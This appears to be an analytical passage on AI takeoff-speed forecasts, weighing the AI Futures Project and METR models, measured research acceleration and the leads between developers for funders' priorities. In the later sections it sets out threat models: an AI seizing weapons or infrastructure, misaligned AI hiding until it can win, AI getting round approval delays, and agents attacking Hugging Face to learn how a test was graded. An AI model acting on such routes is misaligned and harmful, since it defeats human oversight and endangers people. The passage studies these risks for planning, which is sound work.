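Automated coding lets the company set up experiments faster, but it still has limited computing power to run them. Further progress therefore depends increasingly on choosing better experiments. As AI gets better at choosing them, the company learns more from each one, but new ideas also get harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, which a fast takeoff usually requires.

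For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years.

The ratio of 1.2 is the model's median estimate if only research taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the ratio is 0.7 or lower. These ratios somewhat understate takeoff speed because the company also keeps buying computing power. The table shows the resulting odds for Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. The "model" column uses his inputs, and the last column adds his adjustments for what the model leaves out.

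| Time from full automation of coding to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, partly because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Only the top row counts as a fast takeoff here. But the takeoff is timed from when AI can do all the coding, which may be well before it reaches human level at everything else. The time from human level to superintelligence would then be shorter, so 30% may be too low for a fast takeoff by the usual definition.

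### How the forecast changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates affect when takeoff starts. In August, the project also changed its model of takeoff itself. A company has to train a new AI before it benefits from most improvements in software, and including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also gave a 25% chance that bottlenecks missing from the model would prevent AI from going from automated coding to the level of top experts in under six months.

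The latest revision went sharply in the other direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If the AI researcher arrived in the middle of 2027, that would leave about six months between the two milestones. (Superintelligence, as the group defines it, is a further step, and the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down.)

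In the group's model, early takeoffs also tend to be fast. Among simulations in which AI surpasses human coders in 2027, 35% have a doubling ratio of 0.7 or lower, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this pattern was right. He suggested that a later takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

The November forecast may come from a faulty model, which is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily. The team made the forecast in response to an estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. The team then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. But if a fault in the model had made the speedup look so unlikely,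 that fault may affect those simulations too, and the team could not say with confidence where the model had gone wrong. However, several simpler extrapolations gave similar dates for the AI researcher, between late 2027 and mid-2028.

### A simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, February 2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa worried that the larger model was too sensitive to some of its inputs. Changing one of them, which controls whether the growth of AI's abilities speeds up, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

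In the median run of the simpler model, AI automates more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the work, so people always remain a bottleneck. The result suggests that AI could transform research by the mid-2030s even if the more dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model are wrong.

Kwa presents the simpler model as a forecast of timelines only, and it leaves out research taste, which produces the fastest takeoffs in the larger model. Its 2032 date is therefore not evidence for a slow takeoff. If AI reached superhuman research taste in 2032, superintelligence could follow within months. The two models support each other on whether AI research will be automated, but not on how long takeoff will last.

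### What the measurements show

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that doubling rate continued, the time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

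The trend in time horizons helps to forecast when AI will match people at a certain kind of work, but takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after that. A doubling time of 3.6 months is consistent with both a takeoff that stalls for lack of computing power and one that ends within weeks. Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to superintelligence, or even whether any finite one would.

Long tasks are also hard to measure. By January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in its previous set, and had estimated the times for the rest.

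Another problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, and companies can train AI on such tasks much more easily. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a good test takes something close to research taste, so this is evidence that AI had not yet finished the second stage of the AI Futures Model. However, the August revision cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

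Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The acceleration came with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On these three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A better training method can explain this pattern without a feedback loop in which AI improves itself.

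Evidence from inside AI companies is more relevant to the feedback loop. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

Claude's share of the work has risen very steeply, but that share doesn't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ (1 − 0.26)). The true gain could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Even if the share reached 100%, the time experiments take could still limit the speed of research.

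METR tried to estimate the speedup directly and, according to Lifland and colleagues, concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

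This is the best available sign that the feedback loop has begun, and it should raise anyone's estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff. But for takeoff to be over in months, the speedup has to keep growing. If it stayed at twofold, a takeoff that would have lasted six years at the old pace would last three, which is still slow.

### What could slow a takeoff?

The first limit is computing power. In METR's simpler model, if AI can do a share *f* of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as far. At 99% automation, it goes 100 times as far. But research also needs experiments, so with a fixed amount of computing power its pace rises much less:

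research speedup = (1 ÷ (1 − *f*))^α

Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.25, a hundredfold increase in effective labour makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. On this view, even a huge workforce of AI researchers would spend most of its time waiting for chips. Lifland replies that companies with so much labour would turn to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. That would probably help, but nobody knows how much good research of that kind there is.

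In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments is also a likely cause of the acceleration METR saw at Anthropic. If so, AI labour may have contributed less than METR guessed, and future progress would depend more on how quickly companies can get chips.

Experiments outside computing could be a tighter limit. An AI that is superhuman at AI research still has to become superhuman at medicine, persuasion and war, and some forecasters expect this to require data it can't generate by itself. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* illustrates the delay with simulations. An agent that always picked the best available idea took about 9 units of time to finish its discoveries in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one.

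That result is less informative than it looks, because Hendrik Luuk, who wrote the paper, set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one. The agent also tested one idea at a time, while a real AI with access to many laboratories could test hundreds at once. The simulation does show that better choices reduce the number of wasted tests but don't shorten the tests that remain.

Physical production is the slowest of all, since a chip factory takes years to build. Lifland expected AI to speed up hardware production eventually, but with a longer delay than for software. Halstead thought this speedup would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Building times make a takeoff of weeks less likely, as automated factories do for one of decades. A takeoff of one to five years, which is slow by the definition used here, therefore looks more likely.

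An AI that used existing weapons could still avoid some of these delays.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

An AI that is far ahead of other developers' AIs can more easily gain a decisive advantage. The August revision from the AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers, so they are probably at least that far behind. The gaps between the leading American companies are harder to estimate. In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect any one company to gain as large a lead as the winner has in AI 2027.

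With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a lag of seven months means the leader's AI can handle tasks about four times as long as the follower's. That is a big commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how it would let one system defeat everyone else. But if the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would let the leader's AI handle tasks 128 times as long.

The lag could also grow, as it does in AI 2027. If the leader used AI to progress twice as fast as the follower, a seven-month lead would become 19 months after a year.

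Theft could shrink the gap. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained an AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the finished model. A government or the leader's own managers could also order the leader to stop.

Outsiders may also underestimate the lead, because companies use their newest models internally before announcing them. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. A six-week delay matters little when capability doubles every 3.6 months, but a one-month takeoff could start and finish within that time without outsiders knowing.

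Today's gaps between developers are therefore decent evidence that none is close to a decisive advantage now, and that none would gain one early in a slow takeoff, but they are poor evidence about a fast takeoff. Even the present gap is worrying if only the trailing developer has aligned AI, since Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

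Another way to estimate the chance of a decisive advantage is to break the route to it into steps. Luuk lists six conditions, where "quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. The AI either already has the knowledge it needs for a takeover or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something decisive, such as weapons or infrastructure.
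5. Control and knowledge together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do so.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions would give the wrong answer. The second and third are two ways to meet a single requirement, which is having the knowledge in time. The fifth adds no uncertainty, because Luuk assumes that an AI's competence depends only on its intelligence, knowledge and control, so giving it a 50% chance would wrongly halve the result. That leaves four uncertain requirements: superintelligence, knowledge, control and misuse. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

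The steps are clearly not independent. A more intelligent AI is better both at working out what it needs to know and at gaining control. Control also brings knowledge, because an AI that breaks into a laboratory's computers can read the secrets stored on them. Misuse and control are linked even more closely, since an AI with no wish to take over would have no reason to seize weapons. A society that neglects security probably makes several of the steps easier.

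Links like these can change the answer a lot. Suppose that every requirement has a 90% chance in half of possible futures and a 10% chance in the other half. Each requirement still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of meeting all four is about 33%, more than five times the earlier answer. A funder can avoid the error by asking how likely each requirement is to be met *given that the earlier ones have been*.

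Even carefully multiplying the probabilities of Luuk's conditions would not give the probability of the fast takeoff band. The conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe but not necessary for one, because an AI might also cause one by accident. They start from the moment a superintelligence exists, so they could all hold after a twenty-year takeoff. And an AI that gained overwhelming power within a month but waited two years to use it would fail the last condition, even though that case belongs in the fast band.

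The list is more useful for finding the steps that people can make harder. In Luuk's digital simulations, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some of the most important actions needed slow outside approval. Approval delays increased the better agent's completion time by a larger proportion because it wasted little time otherwise. This result is directly relevant to the fourth condition, but only if the AI can't get round the approvals.

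### Where do experts disagree?

There is no expert consensus to rely on. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had not thought carefully about them.

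In November 2026, some prominent people began to expect advanced AI much sooner. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano's view is notable because he wrote one of the best-known arguments for a slow takeoff. Tadepalli, by contrast, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic but grew less comfortable with that position as he thought about it. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models still do badly on open-ended tasks.

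These views come from people who chose to speak up, so they are weak evidence of how many experts are on each side. Most of them are also about when superintelligence will arrive, not how long takeoff will last.

The main disagreement about speed seems to be over the last part of takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that is superhuman at AI research goes on to surpass experts in other fields as a further stage of the same process. Sceptics think other fields have their own bottlenecks. Tadepalli points out that METR's work at Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research, so it can't settle the disagreement. People can therefore accept every measurement from 2026 and still assign the bands very different probabilities.

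### Two readings of the evidence

Suppose one funder thinks the feedback loop is already running and will keep getting stronger, while another thinks it will soon run into shortages of chips, data and experiments. The table shows band weights that fit each view. The numbers are illustrative, and others who share either view could reasonably choose different ones.

| | Feedback reading | Bottleneck reading |
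|---|---|---|
| Chance that takeoff is fast | 60% | 15% |
| Chance that the AI could win at its first attempt, if takeoff is fast | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that the AI could win at its first attempt, if takeoff is slow | 50% | 40% |
| **Weight on limited rogue AI** | 38% | 60% |
| **Weight on slow takeoff** | 20% | 34% |
| **Weight on fast takeoff with decisive advantage** | 42% | 6% |
| Break-even weight on fast takeoff | 35% | 34% |
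| Option that ranks first | Alignment research | Resilience |

The weight on fast takeoff with decisive advantage is the chance of a fast takeoff multiplied by the chance that the AI could then win. For the first funder, this is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. The break-even weights use the invented values from the earlier worked example: 4, 2 and 0 for resilience in the three bands, and 1, 3 and 3 for alignment research. These weights are higher than the 25% in that example because both funders think limited rogue AI is nearly twice as likely as the slow takeoff band.

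The first funder's weight is slightly above break-even. For that funder, alignment research is worth 2.24 and resilience 1.92, so choosing resilience would lose about a seventh of the benefit. The second funder's weight is far below break-even, with resilience worth 3.08 and alignment research 1.80.

Those values may also no longer apply for the first funder. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, a grant made now has about a year to produce results. If alignment research would then achieve only 0.5 in a fast takeoff instead of 3, the funder's break-even weight would rise to 76%, and resilience would rank first. But a year is also too short to build most defences, so the value of 4 for resilience against limited rogue AI would have to be lowered.

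Both rankings are sensitive to how likely the AI is to be strong at its first attempt. If the first funder lowered that chance in a fast takeoff from 70% to 50%, the weight on the fast band would fall to 30% and resilience would rank first, 2.4 to 2.0. The second funder might decide that misaligned AI will usually hide until it can win, and raise the chance to 80% at either speed. Alignment research would then rank first, 2.6 to 2.16, even though that funder would still think a fast takeoff unlikely.

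Nearly all the models and measurements of 2026 are about speed, so they do little to settle this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July acted recklessly instead of waiting, but they were trying to find out how a test was graded. An AI that wanted to take over would have much more to lose by acting early.
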